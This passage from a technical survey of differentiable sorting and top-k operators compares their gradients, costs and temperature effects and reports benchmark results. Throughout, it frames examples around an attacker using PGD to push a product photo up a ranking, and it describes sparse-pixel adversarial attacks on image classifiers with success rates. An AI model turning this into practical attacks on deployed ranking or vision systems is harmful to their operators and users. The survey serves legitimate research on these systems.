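| Error-free, with the added loss | 87.2 | 64.8 | 34.7 | 2.1 |

The monotonic swaps clearly beat the logistic one at equal training time. But in 2021, Petersen and colleagues trained the logistic swap with transformed gaps for up to a million steps and reached 35.4% on 15 images, higher than every figure in that column. Part of the monotonic swaps' advantage may therefore come from faster training.

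Both papers by Petersen and colleagues also list NeuralSort at 9.7% on 15 images, although Prillo and Eisenschlos had raised it to 25.3% by tuning it better. The lead over soft permutation matrices is therefore smaller than it appears in those papers' tables.

The last row of the table changes both the swap and the loss, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. The network that scores the images matters much more than either. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with a small transformer that processes all the images at once, the older monotonic method's score on 15 images rose from 31.8% to 57.3%, and their own method's rose from 34.7% to 74.3%. With the convolutional network, their method scored 12.0% on 15 photographs of house numbers, slightly below the 13.2% of the monotonic swap it was meant to improve.

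Bitonic networks made it practical to train on lists of up to 1,024 images. With four lists per batch, lengthening each list from 32 to 1,024 images raised accuracy on test lists of five from 71.1% to 81.4%. Much of that gain came from having more images in each batch. When Petersen and colleagues kept every batch at 4,096 images, accuracy rose only from 80.3% to 81.4% with longer lists, well within the variation between runs.

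### Gradients from random noise

Berthet, Blondel and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers*, leave the sorting algorithm untouched. They add random noise to the scores, rank the noisy scores exactly, and average the ranks over many draws:

$$r_\varepsilon(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s+\varepsilon Z)\big]\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}r\big(s+\varepsilon Z^{(m)}\big).$$

Here $Z$ is the noise, $\varepsilon$ sets its size and acts as the temperature, and $M$ is the number of draws. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, one draw might turn the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9 into 1.95, 0.93 and 1.02, which have ranks 1, 3 and 2. With Gaussian noise, the average ranks estimate the expected ranks, 1.00, 2.24 and 2.76, which SoftRank calculates from a formula, so an attacker who needs only smooth ranks has no reason to sample. Sampling is useful when no formula exists, because it works with any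 sorting program and can smooth a whole ranking measure.

The average always has a gradient, unlike a projected rank at low strength. For Gaussian noise, its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial r_{\varepsilon,i}}{\partial s_j}=\frac1\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\big[r_i(s+\varepsilon Z)\,Z_j\big].$$

If item $i$ tends to get a smaller rank number when item $j$ receives positive noise, the derivative is negative. The program needs only the noise and the resulting ranks, not the derivative of the sort. *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization* (2026) omits the factor $1/\varepsilon$ from the formula. This doesn't change the gradient's direction, so PGD is unaffected, but the step size in ordinary gradient descent would change with the temperature.

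This estimator's weakness is its high variance. The true slope of C's average rank with respect to its own score is −2.2 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, but single-draw estimates have a standard deviation of about 27. Because ranks are always positive, a single estimate has the same sign as the noise, which is wrong half the time. In the product-photo attack, a wrong sign moves both pixels the wrong way. Reducing the standard deviation to half the size of the slope requires averaging about 600 draws.

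Subtracting C's exact rank of 3 from each sampled rank leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the noise averages to zero. It also lowers the standard deviation to 5.5, so 25 draws give the accuracy that previously took 600. Most single draws then give a gradient of zero, because C overtakes B in only 24% of them. C overtakes B less often as the temperature falls, and at $\varepsilon=0.01$ it almost never does, so the sampled gradient is almost always zero.

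When the desired ranks $r^*$ are known for every item, Berthet and colleagues avoid this estimator with a Fenchel–Young loss, a convex loss whose gradient with respect to the scores is simply

$$\nabla_s L=r^*-r_\varepsilon(s).$$

If the reference order is A, C, B, the gradient is 0 for A, 0.76 for B and −0.76 for C, so gradient descent lowers B and raises C. A single draw now has a standard deviation of only 0.43. The method uses one draw per training example, since training on random batches is noisy anyway. On at least three quarters of the 21 label-ranking datasets tested, the loss did better than the alternatives or came within 5% of them.

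The noise also prevents the scores from bunching together. Without it, the gradient would be the difference between the desired and exact ranks, which is zero once the order is right, however small the gaps between scores. Petersen and colleagues tried training on this difference in their 2022 paper, but training did not converge and the scores collapsed into a narrow range. With noise, a gradient remains until the gaps are large compared with $\varepsilon$.

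### Blackbox differentiation

Random noise tests many directions, most of them irrelevant to the loss. Rolínek, Musil and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Rank-based Metrics with Blackbox Differentiation*, choose one direction from the loss itself. The forward pass ranks the scores exactly. The backward pass starts from $g$, the derivative of the loss with respect to each rank, shifts the scores by $\lambda g$, ranks them again and returns

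$$-\frac1\lambda\Big[r(s)-r(s+\lambda g)\Big].$$

A positive $g_i$ means that the loss falls when item $i$ moves up the list, so the shift raises that item's score. The result is the exact gradient of a continuous function that interpolates between the flat steps of the original loss.

For an attacker who minimises C's rank, $g$ is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The result depends on the step size $\lambda$:

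| $\lambda$ | C's shifted score | New ranks of A, B, C | Gradient for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1, 3, 2 | 0, 2, −2 |
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 2, 3, 1 | 0.83, 0.83, −1.67 |

At 0.5, the gradient moves the two pixels of the product photo in the right directions. At 0.05, the shift is too small to move C past B, so PGD stalls as it does on a hard rank. The product $\lambda g$ determines the size of the shift, so dividing the loss by 100 without changing $\lambda$ can reduce the gradient to zero.

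The method needs only two sorts. Rolínek and colleagues computed average precision and its gradient for a million scores in 7 milliseconds on a GPU, and for 100 million in 0.62 seconds.

When many scores are nearly tied, tiny changes can move a measure based on exact ranks anywhere between its best and worst values. And once a relevant item is even slightly ahead of an irrelevant one, widening the lead doesn't reduce the loss. Rolínek and colleagues therefore subtract half a margin from every relevant score and add half to every irrelevant one before ranking. With a margin of 0.2, a relevant B at 1.0 counts as 0.9 and an irrelevant C at 0.9 counts as 1.0, so B ranks above C only when its original score is more than 0.2 higher.

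In their object-detection test, average precision was 74.2% with cross-entropy, 74.6% with blackbox differentiation and 75.7% after adding the margin. Most of the gain therefore came from the margin rather than from differentiating the ranks. Without the margin, training failed on two of the three image-retrieval datasets. The step size $\lambda$ mattered less, though making it five times larger reduced average precision to 74.3%.

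### A neural network that predicts ranks

*SoDeep* (Engilberge, Chevallier and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to rank scores. Training data are easy to generate, because a program can produce random scores and compute their exact ranks. Training minimises the absolute difference between the predicted and exact ranks. The developer then places the trained network between a scoring model and a ranking loss, and gradients pass through it as through any other network.

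The training scores came from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1, evenly spaced sequences in that range, a standard normal distribution, and mixtures of these. On similar synthetic data with 100 scores per list, the best version, a recurrent network (LSTM) that reads the list in both directions, had an error of 0.0033, compared with 0.0120 for a convolutional version and 0.0350 for a sum of sigmoids. However, the sum of sigmoids used a temperature of 0.1, five times the average gap between 100 scores spread over a range of 2, and would have been more accurate at a lower temperature.

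In predicting how memorable a video is, Engilberge and colleagues reached a Spearman correlation of 0.494 with the recurrent sorter and 0.457 with the sigmoids. Training the same model on squared error alone gave 0.486, so the trained sorter improved little on the simplest loss.

A trained sorter may be wrong on scores unlike its training data. Multiplying every score by 50 leaves the exact ranks unchanged, but it can put the scores far outside the range the sorter was trained on. Engilberge and colleagues warn of this shift and suggest bounding the model's scores, for example by using cosine similarities, or adding an ordinary loss that keeps the scores in that range. The order of the input scores may also matter, since Kim and colleagues note that recurrent networks don't automatically treat a reordered list the same way.

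In *(ASNA) An Attention-based Siamese-Difference Neural Network with Surrogate Ranking Loss function*, Ayyoubzadeh and Royat (2021) use a sorter of this kind to train an image-quality scorer in batches of 16. They illustrate its accuracy with one random list, on which the 16 predicted ranks have a combined error (the root of the summed squared errors) of only 0.12. This is little evidence of how accurate the sorter is on scores from a real model, which may be closer together. They also note that a developer can keep training the sorter on the model's actual scores, because the exact ranks are easy to compute.

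The risk is greater in an attack, because PGD searches for any input that lowers the loss. It may find scores for which the attacker's sorter predicts a better rank while the exact rank stays the same. Rescaling the scores to the training range before each step removes one source of error, and an exact sort after each step shows whether the item has moved.

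## Smooth selection of the top k items

Large recommenders narrow the catalogue in stages, with a slower and more accurate model at each one, and every stage passes its top k items to the next. *Differentiable Fast Top-K Selection for Large-Scale Recommendation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an advertising system of this kind. The order of the k items hardly matters, because the next model scores them again, but a loss on the full ranking would also penalise mistakes in that order.

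Other systems also depend only on which items are in the top k. A translation program that uses beam search keeps the k most likely partial sentences at each step. In a mixture-of-experts network, a router uses top-k selection to assign inputs to parts of the network. The hit ratio, which many attacks on recommenders are meant to change, also depends only on membership in the top k.

The hard top-k mask has a 1 for each selected item and a 0 for every other. Like a hard rank, it has no useful gradient.

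### A curve and a threshold

A smooth mask should have entries between 0 and 1 that add up to k. Without this fixed total, an optimiser could raise every entry at once without choosing between items. Zhu and colleagues also require that a higher score get a higher entry, that adding the same number to all the scores leave the mask unchanged, and that the mask approach the hard mask as the temperature falls.

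One construction meets all of these conditions. It compares each score with a shared threshold $b$, using an S-shaped curve $F$ that rises from 0 to 1:

$$p_i=F\!\left(\frac{s_i-b}{t}\right),\qquad \sum_i p_i=k,$$

where $t$ is the temperature. Raising $b$ lowers every entry, so exactly one threshold gives a total of k. The methods below differ mainly in the curve they use and in how they find the threshold.

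*Differentiable Top-k Operator with Optimal Transport* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2020) splits each item's weight between two targets, "selected" with room for k items and "not selected" with room for the rest. It adds an entropy term and solves the problem by Sinkhorn scaling, as in optimal-transport sorting. With only two targets, each item's selected share is a logistic function of its score, centered on a threshold, with a temperature of half the entropy strength. In the running example, where A, B and C have scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.9, a temperature of 1 and k = 1 give a threshold of 2.03 and a mask of (0.49, 0.26, 0.24). *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) uses the same kind of logistic mask to choose k assets. When items use different amounts of a limited resource, the total amount used has to stay fixed instead of the number of items. For this case, *Spartan*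 (2022) uses a similar two-target transport problem, and *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (2026) uses dynamic programming.

Xie and colleagues proved an error bound proportional to the entropy strength divided by the gap between the last selected score and the first rejected one, so a near-tie elsewhere in the list does not loosen the bound. They used the mask to train a nearest-neighbour image classifier, which reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.3% for an ordinary network trained with cross-entropy.

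Sander and colleagues replace the entropy term with the quadratic penalty from the permutahedron method. The curve becomes a straight line cut off at 0 and 1:

$$p_i=\min\!\left(1,\;\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{s_i-b}{\varepsilon}\right)\right).$$

At strength 2, the mask for the running example is (0.68, 0.18, 0.13). At strength 1 or below, it is exactly (1, 0, 0). Exact zeros save computation in a mixture of experts because an expert can skip any input with a weight of zero. Sander and colleagues trained an image model in which each of 32 experts selected 28 of 400 inputs. Their mask beat hard selection in a single run, but training took 15 hours instead of 10. Exact zeros are a drawback for an attacker because an item with an entry of 0 has no gradient to move it into the top k.

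### LapSum: a threshold in closed form

With a logistic curve, a program has to search for the threshold step by step. Struski, Bednarczyk and colleagues (2025), in *LapSum*, avoid the search by using the distribution function of the Laplace distribution:

$$F(u)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12 e^{u} & u\le 0\\[2pt] 1-\tfrac12 e^{-u} & u>0.\end{cases}$$

An item whose score equals the threshold $b$ gets an entry of one half. Each entry $p_i$ is also the probability that the item's score exceeds $b$ after Laplace noise of scale $t$ is added to it.

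The advantage of this curve is that exponentials split into factors, since $e^{(s_i-b)/t}=e^{s_i/t}\,e^{-b/t}$. Suppose $J$ items score above the threshold. Let $U$ be the sum of $e^{-s_i/t}$ over those items, $V$ the sum of $e^{s_i/t}$ over the others, and $z=e^{b/t}$. The condition on the total becomes

$$J-\frac{Uz}{2}+\frac{V}{2z}=k.$$

Multiplying by $2z$ turns this into a quadratic equation with one positive solution:

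$$z=\frac{J-k+\sqrt{(J-k)^2+UV}}{U},\qquad b=t\ln z.$$

If no item scores above the threshold, $U$ is zero and $z=V/(2k)$.

The program still has to find which items are above the threshold. It sorts the scores and computes what the total would be if the threshold sat at each one. With running sums, each exponential sum takes only one addition and one multiplication to compute from its neighbour's. In the running example at temperature 1, the total would be 0.850 with the threshold at A's score, 1.768 at B's and 1.881 at C's. For k = 1 the threshold must therefore lie between B's and A's scores, so $J=1$. Then $U=e^{-2.0}=0.135$ and $V=e^{1.0}+e^{0.9}=5.178$, which give $z=6.19$ and $b=1.82$. The mask is (0.58, 0.22, 0.20).

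For k = 2, the same calculation gives (0.85, 0.60, 0.55). At this temperature, the two-sigmoid test in ApproxNDCG counted all three items as at least 90% inside the top 2, which cannot happen here because the three values must sum to 2.

LapSum's memory use grows in proportion to $n$, as does its running time apart from the sort. The same sums also give soft ranks of the counting kind, with the Laplace curve in place of the logistic one, so LapSum can compute these ranks for a whole list without comparing every pair. Adding one half to each of the three totals above gives soft ranks of 1.35, 2.27 and 2.38 for A, B and C.

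### The gradient of the LapSum mask

A change in one score affects the mask in two ways. It moves that item's own entry along the curve, and it shifts the threshold, which moves every entry. Let $f_i$ be the slope of the curve at item $i$, and $q_i$ that item's share of all the slopes:

$$f_i=\frac{1}{2t}e^{-|s_i-b|/t}=\frac{\min(p_i,1-p_i)}{t},\qquad q_i=\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}.$$

Raising item $j$'s score by a small amount raises the threshold by $q_j$ times that amount. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to entry $p_i$, then

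$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i}=f_i\Big(g_i-\sum_j q_j\,g_j\Big).$$

The permutahedron method subtracts a plain average over a block of items, while LapSum subtracts a weighted average over the whole list, with most weight on items near the threshold. The backward pass needs no matrix and takes time proportional to $n$.

The formula in the main text of *LapSum* has $q$ where $f$ belongs in one term, but the appendix has the correct version. Struski and colleagues use a negative temperature to select the largest scores and a positive one to select the smallest, so a sign error would select the wrong items.

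For an attacker who wants C in the top 1, the derivative of C's entry at temperature 1 is −0.099 with respect to A's score, −0.052 with respect to B's and 0.152 with respect to C's own. A holds first place, and its score has about twice the effect of B's. In a soft rank at temperature 0.1, by contrast, nearly all of C's slope came from B, although passing B would not put C in first place.

The gradient still fades at low temperatures. The slope of C's entry with respect to its own score is 0.152 at temperature 1, 0.009 at 0.1 and about $4\times10^{-25}$ at 0.01. When a perturbation changes only one item's score, PGD gets the same direction from the mask as from a soft rank or the score itself.

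### DFTopK: a fixed threshold and a loose total

Zhu and colleagues drop the condition on the total. Their operator, DFTopK, puts the threshold halfway between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest scores and applies a logistic curve:

$$p_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{s_i-\theta}{t}\right),\qquad \theta=\frac{s_{[k]}+s_{[k+1]}}{2}.$$

A selection algorithm finds those two scores in linear time on average, without sorting the list. At temperature 1 and k = 1, the three masks compare as follows:

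| Method | Threshold | Mask for A, B, C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve, solved threshold | 2.03 | 0.49, 0.26, 0.24 | 1 |
| LapSum | 1.82 | 0.58, 0.22, 0.20 | 1 |
| DFTopK | 1.50 | 0.62, 0.38, 0.35 | 1.35 |

The difference between LapSum and DFTopK disappears as the temperature falls. LapSum's threshold is 1.516 at temperature 0.1, and *Fast LapSum* (Antczak, Książek and colleagues, 2026) proves that the threshold approaches the midpoint when all the scores are distinct.

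At higher temperatures, LapSum and DFTopK fail in different ways on long lists. Adding 97 more items with C's score of 0.9 makes a list of 100, with k = 1 and the temperature still at 1. LapSum's total stays at 1, but most of it now goes to the low-scoring items and A's entry drops from 0.58 to 0.03, so LapSum needs a lower temperature on a longer list. With DFTopK, A's entry stays at 0.62 however long the list is, but the total rises to about 35.7. The mask then no longer describes a choice of one item, which makes DFTopK unsuitable wherever the total must be limited to k.

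The gradient can also be misleading because the mask's entries need not sum exactly to k. Zhu and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which pushes the entries of relevant items towards 1 and all others towards 0. At temperature 1, each item's gradient is its entry minus its label, except for the two items that set the threshold. For those two, the program also subtracts half the amount by which the mask's total exceeds the number of relevant items.

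Suppose one of the items at 0.9 is the relevant one. The excess is 34.7, so the gradient for A is 0.62 − 17.4 = −16.7, while the gradient for the relevant item is −0.65. Gradient descent raises the irrelevant A about 26 times as fast as the relevant item, because raising A lifts the threshold and lowers all the other entries. In training, this effect may average out because different items are at the boundary in different lists, but it can't average out for an attacker who uses the same loss on one fixed list. Maximising only the target's entry avoids the problem, since the gradient then lowers both boundary items.

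Zhu and colleagues see the weak coupling between items as an advantage. They argue that a soft permutation matrix makes relevant items compete for positions, which a single mask avoids because it has no positions. For example, if A and B both belong in the top 2, raising A's weight in position 1 of the matrix lowers B's weight there, although the task only requires both to be in the top 2.

They tested this on RecFlow, a public dataset from a multi-stage recommender, by changing only the soft operator in an existing training method. The result is the share of 10 correct items that survived both stages of a cascade keeping 20 items:

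| Operator | Joint recall |
|---|---|
| DFTopK | 0.404 |
| SoftSort | 0.399 |
| LapSum | 0.392 |
| NeuralSort | 0.382 |
| Sparse top-k (Sander and colleagues) | 0.344 |
| Differentiable sorting network | 0.247 |

SoftSort, which builds a permutation matrix, beat LapSum, which doesn't, so competition for positions can't fully explain how the methods ranked. Each figure also comes from one random seed. DFTopK ran at a temperature of 500, where every entry of its output is close to one half unless the scores are hundreds apart, so its result is weak evidence that a close approximation of the top k helps.

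A 15-day test on live advertising compared DFTopK only with NeuralSort. DFTopK brought in 0.57% more revenue than NeuralSort with the same training data, and 1.77% more when Zhu and colleagues used the computing time it saved to train on more negative examples, so most of the revenue gain came from its speed.

### Finding the threshold without a full sort

Sorting takes up most of LapSum's running time on lists of millions of scores. Fast LapSum, by Antczak and colleagues, computes the same mask but avoids most of the sorting. An item certain to score above the threshold affects the quadratic equation only through $J$ and $U$, and an item certain to score below it only through $V$. These are a count and two sums, which don't depend on order, so Fast LapSum needs to sort only the items that could fall on either side of the threshold.

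To find those items, Fast LapSum uses the probability behind the Laplace curve. If the program picks a random item and adds Laplace noise to its score, the noisy score exceeds the threshold with probability $k/n$. A sample of noisy scores therefore shows roughly where the threshold lies. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw about $n^{2/3}$ noisy scores and sort them.
2. Choose two of them as a bracket around the expected position of the threshold, with a margin of 5.16 standard deviations on each side.
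3. Read the whole list once, adding up the contributions of items outside the bracket and collecting those inside.
4. Compute the mask's exact total at both ends of the bracket. If k doesn't lie between these totals, widen the bracket and try again, and after four failures fall back on a wider search or a full sort.
5. Sort the items inside the bracket and solve the quadratic equation.

With a million scores and k = 62,500, the sample has 10,000 noisy scores. About 625 of them should exceed the threshold, so the bracket runs from roughly the 500th highest to the 750th.

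The check in step 4 makes the answer exact, up to rounding, even when the sample is unrepresentative. Antczak and colleagues prove that the expected running time is linear if every sample is random and the scores aren't too bunched together. Their software instead takes scores at regular intervals through memory, which is faster, but the proof doesn't cover it. In 80 trials with 10 million scores of various distributions, the first bracket contained the threshold 73 times, and widening it resolved the other seven. For 100 million scores, the median time was 7.2 milliseconds, compared with 1.19 seconds with a full sort. Fast LapSum was also faster than DFTopK on lists of a million or more.

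### Hard selection with a soft gradient

A soft mask is no use on its own when the program must select exactly k items. A mask of (0.58, 0.22, 0.20) would select a bit of everything. Straight-through training, which can also combine a hard permutation matrix with a soft gradient, solves this for masks. With $h$ for the hard mask and $p$ for the soft one, the program uses

$$\hat h=p+\mathrm{stop}(h-p),$$

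where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracketed part as a constant in the backward pass. In the forward pass the two copies of $p$ cancel, leaving the hard mask. In the backward pass only the derivative of $p$ remains.

For k = 1 in the running example, the forward pass selects only A, giving the mask (1, 0, 0). The backward pass still uses the slopes computed above for C's entry, so an optimiser can raise C's score while C is still unselected. As with a hard permutation matrix, this gradient is approximate, so a step may not change the hard selection.

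Sander and colleagues used an entropy-smoothed mask with straight-through gradients to train a small network on handwritten digits with 90% of its weights set to zero. The network reached a test error of 5.9%, similar to the results with their own sparse masks. A soft mask doesn't need exact zeros if the forward pass uses a hard mask.

### Choosing which pixels to change

Antczak and colleagues use straight-through selection to attack image classifiers. The attacker gives every pixel a score and changes only the K pixels with the highest scores, so the ranking is part of the attack rather than the victim model. In attacks that force chosen labels into a classifier's top k, by contrast, the top k is part of the goal.

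Here the attacker may change at most K pixels, each to any colour, whereas ordinary PGD may change every pixel but only by a limited amount. *Sparse-PGD* (2024), an earlier white-box attack under such limits, notes that PGD usually can't find strong perturbations efficiently in this setting. One difficulty is that the allowed images don't form a convex set. For example, if K = 100 and two images differ from the original in 100 pixels each, with no pixels in common, their average differs from it in 200 and is not allowed.

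With $x$ for the original image, $c$ for the replacement colours and $\hat h$ for the straight-through mask, the attacked image is

$$x'=x\,(1-\hat h)+c\,\hat h.$$

The attacker optimises the pixel scores and the replacement colours together. The loss is the classifier's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, so a negative value means a wrong answer. An attacker could replace this loss with a ranking loss to attack an image-retrieval system.

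With this formula, an unselected pixel's score gets a gradient through the soft mask, but its replacement colour does not, because the hard mask multiplies that colour by zero. Since the colours start close to the original image, the score's gradient initially depends on the effect of a small, partly random change in colour. The attack can improve the colour only after selecting the pixel.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs that two networks, ConvNeXt-V2 Tiny and ResNet-50, both classified correctly. Each attack had up to 500 steps and three restarts, while the temperature fell from 1.0 to 0.05. Antczak and colleagues counted a success only if the image still fooled the classifier after they rounded its colours to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. Sparse-PGD and PGD-$L_0$, a version of PGD for limits on the number of pixels, had the same images, pixel budgets and step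 limit. These are the success rates in per cent:

| Classifier and pixel budget | Fast LapSum | Sparse-PGD | PGD-$L_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 10 pixels | 11.9 | 7.2 | 2.3 |
| ConvNeXt, 100 pixels | 78.6 | 47.0 | 20.3 |
| ConvNeXt, 500 pixels | 100.0 | 94.6 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-50, 10 pixels | 24.5 | 15.5 | 4.8 |
| ResNet-50, 100 pixels | 92.6 | 66.3 | 48.2 |
| ResNet-50, 500 pixels | 100.0 | 98.2 | 91.8 |

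The advantage is largest at 100 pixels, where the choice of pixels matters and the budget is large enough for many attacks to succeed. But the table compares whole attacks, and Antczak and colleagues chose the learning rate for their pixel scores separately for each network, using 100 other images. They didn't run their attack with a different soft mask, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from LapSum.

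A second test attacked ConvNeXt on ten photographs of 2.35 to 2.99 million pixels, using the network's own confident predictions as the correct labels. No attack succeeded with 500 pixels. Four succeeded with 1,000 pixels and eight with 2,000, which is less than 0.1% of each image. The original LapSum solver succeeded on the same images, as expected, because both programs compute the same mask. It took about twice as long.

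## Accuracy, usable gradients and computing cost compared

The surrogates in the table below differ in what they return, how their computation grows with the number of items $n$, and whether they can reproduce the hard result at a temperature above zero. The last column lists the items whose scores get a gradient.

| Method | Output | Time | Memory | Exact above temperature zero? | Items with a gradient |
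|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid comparisons | ranks | $n^2$, or $n$ for one item | same | no | all, mainly close rivals |
| NeuralSort, SoftSort | matrix | $n^2$ | $n^2$ | no | all, mainly close rivals |
| Optimal-transport sort | matrix, ranks | $n^2$ per iteration | $n^2$ | no | all, mainly close rivals |
| Permutahedron projection | ranks | $n\log n$ | $n$ | yes, below the smallest gap | only items that share a block |
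| Bitonic sorting network | ranks, or a matrix at higher cost | $n(\log n)^2$ | $n(\log n)^2$ | only with error-free swaps | all, mainly close rivals |
| Random noise, $M$ draws | ranks or a whole measure | $M$ sorts | $Mn$ | no | mainly items that the noise reorders |
| Blackbox differentiation | ranks | two sorts | $n$ | yes, always | items that the shift reorders |
| LapSum | mask or ranks | $n\log n$ | $n$ | no, but the mask adds up to k | all, mainly near the threshold |
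| DFTopK | mask | $n$ | $n$ | no | all through their own entry, two through the threshold |
| Sparse top-k | mask | $n\log n$ | $n$ | yes, at low strength | items with entries between 0 and 1 |

The projection and the sparse mask lose their gradient once they become exact. Blackbox differentiation and error-free swaps keep a gradient only because their backward pass doesn't use the derivative of the forward output. Every other method in the table gives up some accuracy to get a gradient, and the temperature sets how much.

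### Low and high temperatures

Suppose 1,000 items have scores evenly spaced 0.001 apart. The top item's true rank is 1, and the table shows how its sigmoid soft rank changes with temperature. The last column counts the other items with scores close enough to contribute noticeably to the gradient.

| Temperature | Soft rank of the top item | Rivals within five temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.1 | 500 |
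| 0.01 | 7.7 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1.46 | 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00005 | 0 |

At the lowest temperature, the soft rank is almost exact, but the item would get a useful gradient only if another item had nearly the same score. At the highest temperature, half the list contributes to the gradient, but the soft rank being differentiated puts the best item in 70th place.

A very high temperature changes the objective altogether. The sigmoid is close to a straight line near zero, so the soft rank becomes

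$$\tilde r_i\approx\frac{n+1}{2}+\frac{n}{4\tau}\,(\bar s-s_i),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score. Lowering this number only means raising the item's score relative to the average, whether or not it overtakes anyone.

This can lead an optimiser to the wrong choice. Suppose an attacker wants one perturbation of C's photo to improve its position for two queries. C is 0.1 behind a rival on the first query and 1.1 behind a rival on the second. The next step can raise C's score by 0.15 on the first query or by 0.25 on the second, but only the gain on the first changes a hard rank. At temperature 1, the soft rank falls by 0.037 for the first option and by 0.050 for the second, so the optimiser chooses the second. At temperature 0.1, it falls by 0.354 for the first and 0.0002 for the second, so the optimiser chooses correctly. But if C were 1.1 behind on both queries, a temperature of 0.1 would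 supply almost no gradient for either.

### The scale of the scores

A temperature is high or low only relative to the gaps between scores. Most of the operators divide the scores by the temperature, so multiplying every score by 10 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 10.

An optimiser can therefore lower the loss by rescaling the scores without changing their order. In the running example, multiplying the scores by 10 changes the sigmoid soft ranks of A, B and C at temperature 1 from 1.52, 2.21 and 2.28 to 1.00, 2.27 and 2.73. The loss, measured as the summed squared distance from the correct ranks of 1, 2 and 3, falls from 0.84 to 0.14. If the desired order is A, C, B, the same multiplication raises the loss from 0.98 to 1.07, so the optimiser can lower the loss by moving the scores closer together instead of moving C past B.

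Taeyun Kim proves this observation in *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization*. Kim asks whether a soft sort can serve as a normaliser that turns raw scores into rank-like inputs for another model. Such a normaliser should give the same output after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, and its output for one sample should not depend on the other samples in the batch.

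Kim's counterexample to the first requirement has two items with scores $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the output

$$Q=\frac{e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)^2}}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)^2}},$$

where $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. With $\beta=1$ and scores of 1 and 0, the output is 0.269. Doubling the scores to 2 and 0 leaves the order unchanged but lowers the output to 0.018, a shift of 0.251. The general proof is equally short. Stretching the scores increases the gap, and $Q$ strictly decreases as the gap grows, so the output must change.

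Kim calls this a SoftSort-type operator, but SoftSort uses the absolute gap, not its square. With the absolute gap, the formula gives exactly the weight that SoftSort places on the lower-scored item in first position. That weight falls by 0.150, from 0.269 to 0.119, when the scores double. Kim extends the result to strictly convex functions of the gap, which excludes the absolute value, but the argument needs only a function that grows with the gap. The conclusion therefore holds for SoftSort too, though the shift is smaller than with the squared gap.

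The second requirement is less damaging. In Kim's example, at a low temperature, a score of 0 has a normalised soft rank close to 1 when the other scores in the batch are lower and close to 0 when they are higher. An exact rank changes in the same way, because it is a position relative to other items. A batch rank is therefore unsuitable as a fixed description of one sample, but this dependence on the batch is not a fault in a ranking loss.

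Kim also proves that any operator meeting the requirements is a function of the exact ranks alone, so it has zero gradient wherever the ranks do. An operator with a nonzero gradient there must therefore be somewhat sensitive to the gaps between scores. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation removes the effect of multiplying them all by a positive constant, and using cosine similarities keeps them between −1 and 1. Neither stops an optimiser from changing some gaps without changing the order.

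### Measurements at different temperatures

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, tested how closely a surrogate should follow NDCG when developers train a language model on ranked answers. Each prompt in their data has eight responses, graded by a reward model. The language model's score for a response is

$$s=\beta\log\frac{\text{probability under the model in training}}{\text{probability under the starting model}},$$

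and training tries to put the eight scores in the same order as the grades. ApproxNDCG and NeuralNDCG depend on these scores only after division by a temperature, so changing $\beta$ with everything else fixed is a pure change of temperature.

The table converts each $\beta$ into the temperature that applies to the logarithm itself. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model to the starting model, the small Qwen2-0.5B. The two temperature columns are not comparable because NeuralSort sums distances over the whole list.

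| $\beta$ | ApproxNDCG temperature | ApproxNDCG win rate | NeuralNDCG temperature | NeuralNDCG win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 55.56 | 100 | 59.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 58.66 | 20 | 63.92 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 61.46 | 10 | 64.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60.04 | not reported | not reported |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 58.71 | 2 | 58.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 56.61 | not reported | not reported |

Both losses work best at an intermediate temperature. Zhao and colleagues saw the same decline when they lowered NeuralNDCG's temperature directly, and they offer two explanations. A closer approximation has more plateaus where the gradient is practically zero. It also forces a strict order on responses of nearly equal quality, which can make good responses less likely. (They write in an appendix that raising ApproxNDCG's steepness makes it less accurate, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

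Plateaus can't be the whole explanation. A logistic loss on all pairs of responses contains no ranks, yet its win rate fell from 63.82 to 56.12 when $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.5. At its best, this pairwise loss was within half a point of NeuralNDCG's 64.25. Removing the Sinkhorn scaling that makes NeuralNDCG's columns add up to 1 lowered NeuralNDCG's win rate to 57.32, so losing part of the gains in the soft sort did far more harm than replacing NDCG with a pairwise loss.

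The choice of operator can matter very little when the loss suits the task. Struski and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier on ImageNet-1K with NeuralSort, SoftSort, optimal transport, a sorting network and LapSum. When the loss gave equal weight to putting the correct class first and putting it in the top 5, top-1 accuracy was between 86.24% and 86.30% for all five. When the loss rewarded only the top 5, top-1 accuracy ranged from 18% with SoftSort to 86% with optimal transport, while top-5 accuracy stayed between 94.8% and 98.0%. A loss that ignores the order within the top 5 doesn't directly train the classifier to put the correct class first, and the operators differ in how much of that order they impose themselves.

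### Newton Losses

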